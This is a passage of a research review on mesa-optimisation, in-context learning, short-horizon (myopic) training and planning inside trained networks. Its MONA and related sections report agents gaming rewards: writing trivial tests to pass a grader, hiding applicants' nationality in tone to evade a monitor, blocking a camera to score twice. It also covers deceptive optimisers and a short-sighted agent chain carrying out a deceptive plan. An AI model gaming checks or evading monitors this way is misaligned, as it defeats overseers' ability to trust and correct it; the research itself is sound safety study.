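The researchers also tested the trained networks on a different task without retraining them. Each sequence now alternated between inputs and their labels, and the same hidden matrix determined every label from its input. The networks improved as they saw more examples, but less than they could have. Their copying layer joins every pair of neighbours, so with $n$ examples it also joins $n-1$ labels to the unrelated inputs that follow them, and the later layers fit to those pairs too. Performance improved considerably when the researchers trained a separator token to put between the examples.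 The problem resembles that of the agent that walks to red objects, on a smaller scale, because a learned procedure still works competently in a new setting but optimises an objective that is slightly wrong there.

It is debatable whether the one-layer network searches. It never calculates $L_t$ or compares two values of $\Phi$. It computes a weighted sum, and the objective appears only in the researchers' explanation of why that sum predicts well. The network could just as well be described as using a learned heuristic that adds up what followed earlier vectors, in proportion to their similarity to the current one. The deeper networks fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition better because they refine an estimate over several layers, but they do so on a problem whose answer has a known formula.

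### Building the solver in

If transformers spend several layers approximating a solution, a layer that solves the problem outright should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues built one and called it the mesa-layer. At each position it computes

$$\hat{\Phi}_t = \arg\min_\Phi \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \left\| v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \right\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\left\|\Phi\right\|^2,$$

where $k_{t'}$ and $v_{t'}$ are vectors that the layer derives from each token using learned weights, and the last term discourages large values of $\Phi$. A single mesa-layer outperformed six layers of linear attention. A network with one ordinary attention layer followed by one mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer transformers on all three types of sequence they tried. Its ordinary layer had learned the copying step, which suggests that training left the fitting to the layer built for it.

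This is a form of the hard-coding proposal, and later work tried it on real text. The 2023 layer was very slow to train because it had to process a sequence one position at a time. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that processes many positions in parallel, and used it in place of attention in language models of up to a billion parameters, trained on up to 50 billion tokens. Each head solves its own fitting problem for every token with a standard iterative method, normally in 30 steps. Letting each head stop once its answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine steps with no loss of performance.

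On average, the billion-parameter MesaNet predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size. It scored 45.0% on reasoning tasks that depend on distant context, against the transformer's 45.5%. It was better at unscrambling words after seeing a hundred examples (10.1% against 7.0%) but much worse at recalling facts from its input (41.8% against 52.3%). It also does considerably more computation for each token than other recurrent designs.

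Optimisation is still partly learned when the optimiser is built in. The design guarantees that the network optimises something and fixes the form of the objective, which is always a squared error. But training decides what $k$ and $v$ are, and therefore what each head predicts and from what. Von Oswald and colleagues describe training as discovering the objectives, though not the optimisers. These objectives vary a lot. In every layer, one or two heads have a problem that gets harder to solve as the text gets longer, while the problems of most other heads stay easy.

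An auditor therefore knows where the objective is and can calculate its value for any text, but the numbers are as hard to interpret as other activations. Nobody chooses what these objectives are about, unlike in the original hard-coding proposal. The ordinary layers around each mesa-layer could also learn to optimise, and good scores don't show whether they have.

### Conditions for a learner to form

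The experiments show that gradient descent can find an in-context learner, but they don't establish when it will. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) answered that question exactly for one layer of linear attention trained on sequences whose coordinates evolve separately. They proved that training produces a network that performs one step of gradient descent if the coordinates of the first vector are independent, average to zero and are not too prone to extreme values. The full condition is slightly broader, and the proof assumes a convenient starting point for the weights. If every sequence instead starts from a vector of ones, the trained network does not perform plain gradient descent, and simulations suggest that it uses a variant with rescaled inputs.

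The learner that forms can be a bad one. When the first vector comes from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, training on long sequences sets the effective step size to the ratio of the fourth moment to the sixth. For a new sequence, the average prediction is then the true value multiplied by

$$\frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} \times \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{5}.$$

A longer context does not help, because the network can take only one step of fixed size. The network predicts correctly only from special starting vectors, such as those with a single non-zero coordinate of fixed size. Training can thus produce an internal learner on data that the learner predicts poorly, at least when the architecture allows nothing better. The result also depends on how the starting vector is distributed, which a rule about network design would not cover.

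The variety of training tasks also matters, as the toy model of task diversity predicts. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) varied the number of different regression tasks in the training data while keeping the total number of sequences fixed. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of an ideal predictor designed for problems drawn only from the training tasks. The transformer did very well on those tasks but could not solve new ones. With many more training tasks, its errors no longer matched the ideal predictor's, and it could solve new tasks. For small transformers, the change came at about $2^{11.5}$ tasks, or roughly 2,900, and training four times as long made little difference to the learning curves.

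These figures come from small networks and one kind of problem, so they are weak evidence of how narrow a real service would have to be. They do show what narrowing might achieve. A network trained on 64 tasks still uses its context to work out which of the 64 it is facing, but it can only give answers that training supplied. However, it weighs the candidate tasks by how well each fits the examples, which looks more like a search than a gradient step does.

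In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied how the statistics of the training data affect in-context learning. They used sequences of labelled images in which a network could either find the answer in the context or memorise it. In-context learning emerged most readily when there were many classes, when images of a class varied, and when the same class often appeared several times in one sequence. Text has similar properties. For example, a rare name that appears once in an article often appears again soon. If some classes were moderately more common than others, a network could memorise the common ones and use the context for the rest.

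In their experiments, such data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks. This fits poorly with the prediction that carrying state from step to step encourages internal optimisers. One plausible reason is that attention can access every earlier example, while a recurrent network has to compress them into a fixed amount of state. The amount of state seems to matter for general learning. But MesaNet and the other recurrent models in its comparison have large states, and several of them beat the transformer at unscrambling words from examples.

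### In-context learning that fades

An internal optimiser is a lasting concern only if it survives further training. Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of experiment for up to 50 million steps.

The main network had 12 layers and trained on handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images of each. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images, then one to classify. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the last image, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. To see which method it used, the researchers tested it on sequences with two classes labelled 0 and 1 at random, where memorised labels don't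 help and guessing scores 50%.

Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then sank back, while the training loss kept falling. A developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed. Memorisation slowly took over, even though copying from the context was enough to solve every training example. Changes to the network and the data affected the timing:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
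|---|---|
| More layers | Fades at a similar rate |
| Wider layers | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More classes | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More images per class | Higher peak up to a point, but faster fading |
| Some classes moderately more common | Later peak, slower fading |
| Some classes far more common | Never appears |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | No fading during the experiment |
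| Stronger penalty on large weights | Fades again |

L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, was the most reliable way to make in-context learning last. Singh and colleagues infer that copying from the context needs smaller weights than memorising the labels. This fits the compression argument, because pressure towards compact solutions preserved the general procedure and weakened the memorised answers. They also applied the penalty to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning faded more slowly when they penalised the image encoder or the layers where transformers are thought to store facts, but not when they penalised attention alone.

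A developer who wanted to get rid of an in-context learner might therefore remove the penalty and train for much longer. Users would lose an ability they value, and the method could work only where the network has something to memorise instead. In the sequence-prediction experiments, the hidden matrix changed every time, so the network had nothing to memorise instead and there was no obvious reason for the learner to fade.

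### Competition and shared parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied why in-context learning fades by reproducing the effect in a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network consisted of two attention layers and was trained on 12,800 classes, with two labelled images before each query.

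The network ended up with a hybrid strategy. It learned which label belongs to each image, but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context. When the correct label appeared next to the wrong image, the final network still chose it 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also swapped the labels of the two context images, so that relying on the context and relying on the weights would give different answers. The network relied on the context early in training and on its weights later. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

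During the in-context phase, the first layer copies each image onto the label that follows it. The second layer then looks for a label whose attached image matches the query and outputs it. Later, the first layer stops copying, and the second looks for the label that the query's class had in training. The second layer itself barely changes. When Singh and colleagues put its final weights into earlier versions of the network, every version after the first plateau behaved as it had originally.

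The two strategies thus compete for the first layer and share the second. Oddly, this sharing made in-context learning appear faster when it was not the only strategy that worked. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a fully trained network. A second layer from a network whose training had never required in-context learning could also help, but only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that training. If the hybrid strategy had already formed completely, in-context learning never appeared.

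The researchers captured this in a small model. Let $E_{\text{context}}$ be the error of the in-context strategy, which needs the parts $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let $E_{\text{weights}}$ be the error of the hybrid, which needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. Gradient descent minimises

$$\left(E_{\text{context}} + \mu\right) E_{\text{weights}} + \alpha \left\| a \otimes d \right\|^2.$$

The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, which stand for the rival uses of the first layer. When $\mu$ is positive, the in-context strategy can never be quite as good as the hybrid. The hybrid is slower to learn because $d$ has 160 numbers and $a$ has 20. In simulations, $a$ is nearly complete when $d$ catches up and pushes it back to zero.

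If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy should remain dominant permanently. The researchers suspected that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because the matching image in the context was usually a different drawing of the same character. When they made the two images identical, in-context learning lasted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. The architecture had not changed, so a small change to the data determined whether in-context learning lasted.

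### Forgetting on purpose

Repeatedly wiping part of a network's memory is another way to keep the network from relying on it. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied a kind of in-context learning that has to work even for words the network has never seen. A person who reads "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun. The researchers tested for this ability in MultiBERTs, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. They replaced words with random embeddings (the numbers that represent a token at the input) and used a probe to read the part of speech from a middle layer. The probe's accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance.

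The MultiBERTs were trained on books and Wikipedia, so fading also occurs with natural text. Ordinary in-context learning, with familiar words, declined much more slowly.

Anand and colleagues tried active forgetting, which resets all the embeddings every 1,000 steps, in small networks with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The networks became nearly perfect on unseen tokens, but they could no longer store anything useful in the embeddings. When the researchers stopped the resets at a suitable point partway through training, the networks kept the in-context strategy for rare and unseen tokens and memorised the common ones. L2 regularisation did not achieve this, although it had preserved the ordinary kind of in-context learning in the experiments with characters.

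They also tried a version on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. During 2,000 steps of extra training, they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings and restored the original embeddings after each update. The model became much better at simple syllogisms about unknown words, while ordinary extra training did not help.

Among these experiments, the temporary resets come closest to testing consolidation. A strategy that formed under the resets survived after they stopped, through a period of ordinary training that would normally have replaced it. But the strategy might be only a rule such as "the word after 'the' is a noun", which involves no optimisation. The networks trained on characters also just find a match and copy a label.

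The fading results therefore concern mechanisms closely related to the regression learner, rather than the learner itself. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that their copying step is the same as the first stage of the match-and-copy mechanism. In the 2025 dissection, the network lost that stage when in-context learning faded. A regression learner might disappear in the same way if the network could memorise the answers instead, but none of these experiments tested that.

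### Language models and goals

Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning in language models trained on ordinary text matches gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues list several rival explanations. A model might infer which of many familiar topics a text belongs to, average earlier answers by similarity, or retrieve suitable continuations. The 2023 experiments are evidence against simple matching and copying on the data they used. As the vectors gained dimensions, a matching method's predictions got worse, while a fitted linear model's barely changed. The trained networks' later attention layers also came closer to being linear, whereas matching depends on softmax being far from linear. But in text, the same word often recurs exactly, and matching then works very well.

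The mesa-layer provides an indirect test of whether ordinary transformers do this kind of regression. Von Oswald and colleagues argued that if transformers approximate it, a layer that does it perfectly should improve them. MesaNet, which uses such layers in place of attention, only equalled the transformer overall and was much worse at recalling facts from the text. This suggests that attention in language models does a good deal besides regression. Some heads may still do regression too, and von Oswald and colleagues say that more work is needed outside controlled settings.

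Even where the match is nearly exact, the learner has no goal concerning the outside world. Its options are settings of a temporary linear model, and its criterion is how well that model fits the input sequence. The objective $L_t$ takes the sequence as given, so it doesn't reward making future inputs easier to predict. The fitted model disappears with the input, but the procedure and the form of its criterion persist in the weights. The false pairs in the labelled-example task show that they can carry over to a situation they don't suit. This learner would resemble the red-seeking maze agent only if its options were actions and its criterion concerned their results.

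## Experiments with short-horizon training

The regression learner's criterion applies only to the sequence in its input. A developer might want an agent's goals to be similarly limited, because an agent whose goals cover only its current action gains nothing by hiding an objective until training is over. Short-horizon training, also called myopic training, tries to produce such agents by rewarding each action only for its immediate results.

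### Three meanings of "myopic"

Researchers use "short-horizon" for three properties that don't always occur together. The reward may cover a single step, so that training ignores an action's later effects. In a network that reads a sequence, developers may block gradients so that an error at one position can't change what the network learns to compute at earlier positions. Or the trained system itself may choose actions without regard to later steps, which is the property that would matter most for safety.

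A network trained on one-step rewards can still learn a goal that extends beyond one step. Suppose a robot in an open hall earns a point for every step that brings it closer to its charger, and training credits each step only with its own point. One network could learn to take whichever step brings the robot closer right now. Another could learn the goal of being at the charger and plan a route there. In an open hall, both take the same steps and earn the same points, so training doesn't favour either. If a wall is in the way, the first network pushes the robot against it, while the second moves the robot away from the charger for a while to get round it.

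*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about language models, which learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

### One-step optimisation with a far-sighted overseer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

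where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the sum. An agent trained this way has no incentive to prepare for anything, so it would be useless at many tasks. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", gets the missing foresight from an overseer:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The environment gives an immediate reward $r^I$, which is often zero.
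3. An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task and gives an approval score $r^A$, without seeing what actually happens next.
4. Training makes the action more likely if $r^I + r^A$ is high. No reward from later steps counts towards it.

MONA targets strategies that earn a high score in an undesired way and need at least two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a strange preparatory step credit when it leads to reward later, whereas MONA gives it credit only if it looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that a MONA agent choosing an action could gain by controlling its present situation, reward and approval, but not by controlling anything later. It could still gain by fooling the overseer about the present action.

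The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the coding environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model scores the tests for correctness but is not told to check how much of the problem they cover. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a counting problem, it might test only an empty list, which code that always returns zero would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

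In the loan environment, the agent rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances in more doubtful terms than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

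Pressure from the monitor may not explain why the ordinary agent hid the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still encoded nationality without mentioning it.

The last environment is a small grid where the agent should push one block into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a block going in, but an agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can score twice. Each block adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so cheating raises the total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The agent didn't learn to block the camera when training optimised one step ahead, but it did when the horizon was long enough. The approval came from a policy that already behaved properly, and the researchers added noise to imitate a worse overseer. With very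 noisy approval, an agent that optimised only one step ahead often failed at the task. Agents with somewhat longer horizons still succeeded without cheating, in a range that David Lindner, one of the researchers, put at roughly five to fifteen steps.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring an agent closer to the choice that full optimisation would make. Lindner described a counterexample like this one, with two paths:

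| Steps counted | Path with rewards +1, −10, +100 | Path with rewards −1, +10, −100 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | −1 |
| Two | −9 | 9 |
| Three | 91 | −91 |

An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the wrong path, while one that looks one step ahead takes the right path by luck. Lindner said the team had not found assumptions that they were happy with and that would give theoretical guarantees.

There is also some doubt about why MONA worked in the coding task. On AXRP, Filan pointed out to Lindner that trivial tests are correct tests, so they should earn full marks for the test-writing step even under MONA. Lindner replied that the model doesn't start out writing trivial tests and that MONA doesn't push it towards them. He also thought the model that graded the tests probably gave thorough ones higher marks, despite its instructions. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness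 alone. MONA's success there may therefore depend partly on how the model initially wrote tests and how the grader scored them.

### When the overseer imagines the future

Under MONA, foresight comes from the overseer rather than from training, so much depends on how the overseer forms a judgement. Farquhar and colleagues tested a shortcut in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval for the rewriting step. The agent cheated again, learning to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to that tone.

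They therefore rank approval methods by how much each one depends on real outcomes. In the safest method, the overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole episode and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Richard Ngo had raised a related objection in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. An overseer who only imagines an outcome can still misjudge it. For example, an overseer might approve the first paragraph of an AI's book because they expect the finished book to sell well, without realising that it would be propaganda for AI. The AI would then earn reward for long-term manipulation even though the training horizon is only one step.

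Lindner agreed that such a strategy could score best under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because each small step towards it would have to look good by itself. Filan offered an admittedly unrealistic example in which each step does look good. An AI that designs chemicals happens to find one that would make the overseer slightly woozy. The overseer imagines taking it and giving a thumbs up, and so gives a thumbs up now, which leads training towards stronger chemicals. Lindner did not object to the logic, but said the question was how likely such cases are.

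In both examples the overseer foresees a good result but misses the bad way the AI would get it. The overseer would have no reason to approve without foreseeing the good result, and would disapprove if they also foresaw how the AI would get it. Improving an overseer's forecasts without improving their understanding is therefore risky. For example, if a prediction market supplied the approval in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would approve without learning why.

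An agent limited to plans that its overseer appreciates will also miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Filan disputed the example because Lee took the move seriously and commentators soon saw some sense in it. He suggested testing the idea directly by training a Go program with approval from a program at the level of a good amateur and seeing how far it surpasses that level. Lindner expected MONA agents to become better than people at many tasks, because judging a plan is easier than inventing it, but did not claim they could match ordinary reinforcement learning with a well-specified reward.

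The three environments provide little evidence about this drawback, because the researchers built each reward so that an agent could exploit it. This is partly why MONA scores well on the real goal. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, and Lindner said he most wanted later work to include a realistic test.

The MONA experiments also didn't test whether short horizons prevent internal optimisers. They compared scores and behaviour, and did not examine the networks' internal structure. Filan asked whether MONA mostly concerned outer alignment (bad behaviour that training rewards) rather than inner alignment (bad behaviour from goals that a model has for other reasons), and Lindner agreed. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA only removes the incentive from reinforcement learning, so a model that got its goals from another part of training could still pursue them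 over many steps. A MONA agent could also search within each step for the action its overseer would like best.

### Learners that change their own inputs

A one-step reward may not even produce short-sighted behaviour. A system that recommends news can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by changing them until they are easier to predict. If training credits each recommendation only with its immediate result, the system should never learn to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

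One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't see:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while an agent that always defects gets −0.5. With $\gamma = 0$, an agent should defect, and agents trained with a simple method almost always did.

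Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, with slightly altered training settings. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own training still had a one-step horizon, but the outer loop favoured agents whose earlier cooperation was now increasing their rewards. Similarly, in a prediction task, learners came to predict one number less accurately because this made another number less variable, and therefore easier to predict, on the next step.

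Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, also cooperated without selection over longer periods. With $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent tends to repeat its moves, so much of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when the reward is 0, and much of its experience of defecting comes just after it has defected, when the reward is −0.5. Its reward estimates for the two actions therefore end up about equal. The agent behaves as if it valued future reward, and a purely behavioural test would wrongly attribute foresight to it, because its estimates reflect a correlation between actions and rewards rather than the effect of each action.

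A more capable agent could reach the same behaviour by reasoning. Suppose it cares only about its present reward, but believes that its earlier self thought exactly as it does now. If it cooperates, its earlier self probably did too, so it can expect a reward of 0 instead of −0.5. Alignment researchers call this reasoning superrationality. It could let a series of agents with short-sighted goals carry out a long plan, including a deceptive one. So even a goal limited to the current action would not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

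Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step, so that another learner benefits from any investment. In the two simple tests, this reduced the undesired behaviour nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. However, with ten learners and an outer-loop update after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

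Short-horizon training did not work in a simulated news service, where the articles that users saw changed both their interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, users changed less under population-based training than under ordinary training. A weak recommender that passes a safety test may therefore fail the same test once it improves.

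Developers also run an outer loop when they choose which trained model to keep. A company that trains ten short-sighted recommenders and keeps the one that performs best after a month is selecting for effects over that whole month. A company that trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the best final results would also be selecting for longer-term effects.

### Cutting off gradients from later tokens

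Language models offer a way to test blocked gradients separately from rewards. When a transformer trains on a text, its loss at each position covers only the next token. But later positions read the activations of earlier ones through attention, so training also adjusts the computation at each position to help the positions after it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two effects by writing the gradient as

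$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j,$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$. The terms with $j > i$ reward position $i$ for being useful later. Their myopic training leaves those terms out. Later positions can still read everything that earlier ones computed, but no longer influence what earlier positions learn to compute.

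The experiments use myopic training to compare two explanations of why a model's activations contain information about tokens it has not yet written. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it is useless for the next token. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too. If myopic training makes predictions much worse, ordinary models must rely on pre-caching.

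A transformer will pre-cache when the task requires it. In an artificial task, the model received a random number $x_n$ at each position and had to output either a sum of ten sines, $\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10})$, or simply $x_n$. A two-layer network struggles to compute all ten sines at once but can easily compute one at each position in advance. When every position required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. When only 1% of positions required it, about 90% of the sines were never needed, yet the ordinary model's error was only 0.096 on the same scale, against 1.10 for the myopic model. Probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary model's first layer, although the current output did not depend on it.

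In ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2 and 124 million parameters from scratch, and measured their average loss per token:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, about 94% as much. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but it soon fell behind. Preparing for later tokens also did very little harm to the ordinary model's next-token predictions. A model that used the ordinary model's earlier activations but specialised in the next token had a loss of 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

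Wu and colleagues compared models from Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million upwards, larger models lost more performance from myopic training. This evidence is weaker because they started from published models that had already had ordinary training, then trained them a little further in each way. Some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of changing what a large model has already learned. All the texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparation. Still, the trend counts against blocking gradients as a safety measure, since the loss in performance seems to grow in the models where developers would most want to use it. Other researchers have causal evidence that larger language models choose some words in advance.

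A model that pre-caches, for example by storing a sine for later, is not thereby pursuing a goal or comparing options. Blocking gradients from later losses also wouldn't prevent every internal learner. In the one-layer networks of von Oswald and colleagues, attention reads the inputs directly, so a later loss has no earlier computation to shape, and myopic training should produce the same one-step regression learner. Wu and colleagues suggest the more modest benefit that a model might be easier to understand if everything it computed at a position served the next token.

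### Predictors as an alternative to agents

Developers could also build a system that only answers questions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a Scientist AI, in which a world model generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate how probable an answer is. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

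They argue that a predictor needs no goals of its own, and that it can model agents, even deceptive ones, without being an agent itself. To keep it from becoming one, developers would fix the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world, so that it could not learn to exploit its influence as Krueger and colleagues' learners did. The plan also excludes persistent recurrence. Users could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect, so that it could not, for example, make an election forecast come true by publishing it.

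The usual reply is Hubinger and colleagues' warning that machinery for predicting planners could also plan for the network itself. But a network that looks for good chess moves in order to predict a strong player does not thereby acquire the goal of winning. Its goal depends on which comparisons decide its final output. If it compares moves only to work out what the player will do, and then reports a probability, the long-term goal belongs to the player it is modelling.

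That separation is harder to maintain when people act on the predictions. If a user keeps asking what an excellent engineer would do next and carries out every answer, the user and the predictor together pursue the imagined engineer's goals over many steps.

Bengio and colleagues also say that their training objective has a single best solution, which the system would approach with more computing power. This would determine what probabilities the system should give, but not how it computes them. A system that looks for theories that fit the data might well search among them, and so count as an internal optimiser. Its criterion would then be accuracy, as in the regression learners, and the safety of the design would depend on accuracy remaining its only criterion.

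### Would training find a short-sighted imitator?

A model that predicts human answers and outputs its predictions is a short-sighted imitator. It can reproduce a far-sighted person's plan without weighing the consequences itself. A deceptive optimiser might give the same answers in training for its own reasons. If training favours short descriptions, it will tend to favour whichever of the two models has the shorter description.

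The imitator has a natural advantage over a deceptive optimiser. To predict text, a large language model must learn a lot about how people respond, so further training need only add something like "give this person's response in this situation". For a deceptive optimiser, training has to add a goal and a way of pursuing it. If each extra bit of description halves the chance that training finds a program, a program that needs 20 extra bits is about a million times less likely to be found.

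However, the network has to store a correction wherever the imitator's prediction differs from the answer in the training data, and each correction adds length. A deceptive optimiser that works out exactly what training rewards may need fewer corrections. Suppose the imitator is 50 bits shorter but needs 60 more bits of corrections. It is then 10 bits longer in total, which makes it about a thousand times less likely than the optimiser. Building in an imitator by hand would not solve this, because training could still add an optimiser to make up for the imitator's errors. A short-sighted predictor may also answer very badly in situations that the training set doesn't cover, if it has learned to predict what the training set would contain rather than what a person would say.

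Under these assumptions, short-sighted imitators usually have shorter descriptions than deceptive optimisers, but the assumptions are strong. They treat a trained network as a compact program that reuses its parts freely, and they assume that description length alone determines what training finds. Current networks seem closer to collections of circuits that interpolate between examples. If networks did work like compact programs, the training data would also affect the comparison, because an efficient program gives shorter names to the concepts it uses more often. Under the simplest such scheme, a concept used twice as often would have a name one bit shorter. Whether the imitator or the deceptive optimiser had the shorter description could therefore depend on what the training data was mostly about.

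## Planning found inside game-playing networks

Those estimates depend on whether a trained network works like a compact program or like a collection of separate circuits, and the most direct way to find out is to examine a network's internals. Games suit this work because researchers know what planning in them involves and can tell a good plan from a bad one. The most detailed results come from the recurrent Sokoban agents, which had no built-in planner.

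### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The researchers tested each condition on a DRC(3,3) agent, which runs its three layers three times before every move. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

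The researchers first had to guess what form a plan might take inside the network. They gave each square of the board two labels, one for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and one for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is one of the four directions or "never". The correct labels aren't known until the agent has finished the level, so a probe that reads them from the activations early on is predicting the agent's future behaviour.

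Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square. The simplest probes predicted a label with five possible values from those 32 numbers alone, which takes only 160 weights, far too few to solve a puzzle. They did much better than similar probes that read the board instead. Letting probes also read the neighbouring squares' numbers made little difference, so the agent apparently stores its plan for a square in that square's numbers.

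To see whether the agent evaluates its plans, the researchers watched the labels change as the agent computed. Several paths grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much as in a search that works from both ends. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have stopped the agent from getting behind the box to push it further. After a few more rounds of computation, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves also became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five steps. This evidence is weaker than the probe results because the examples come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, and an improvement in the plan doesn't show how the network distinguished the better route from the worse one.

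The third condition has the best support. A trained probe has a vector $w_k$ for each value $k$ of a label, and adding this vector to the memory at square $(x, y)$,

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k,$$

should make the agent plan as if that value were correct. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors for comparison.

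| Layer edited | Agent's own route | With random vectors | Route of a box | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random vectors varied widely between sets, but the trained vectors did much better on average in every row. In the examples shown, the probes also decoded a new plan after the edit, so the vectors seem to do more than block a move.

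The researchers also examined snapshots of the agent taken every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well. That fits with the agent using the time to plan, although both measures might have risen simply because the agent was becoming more skilled.

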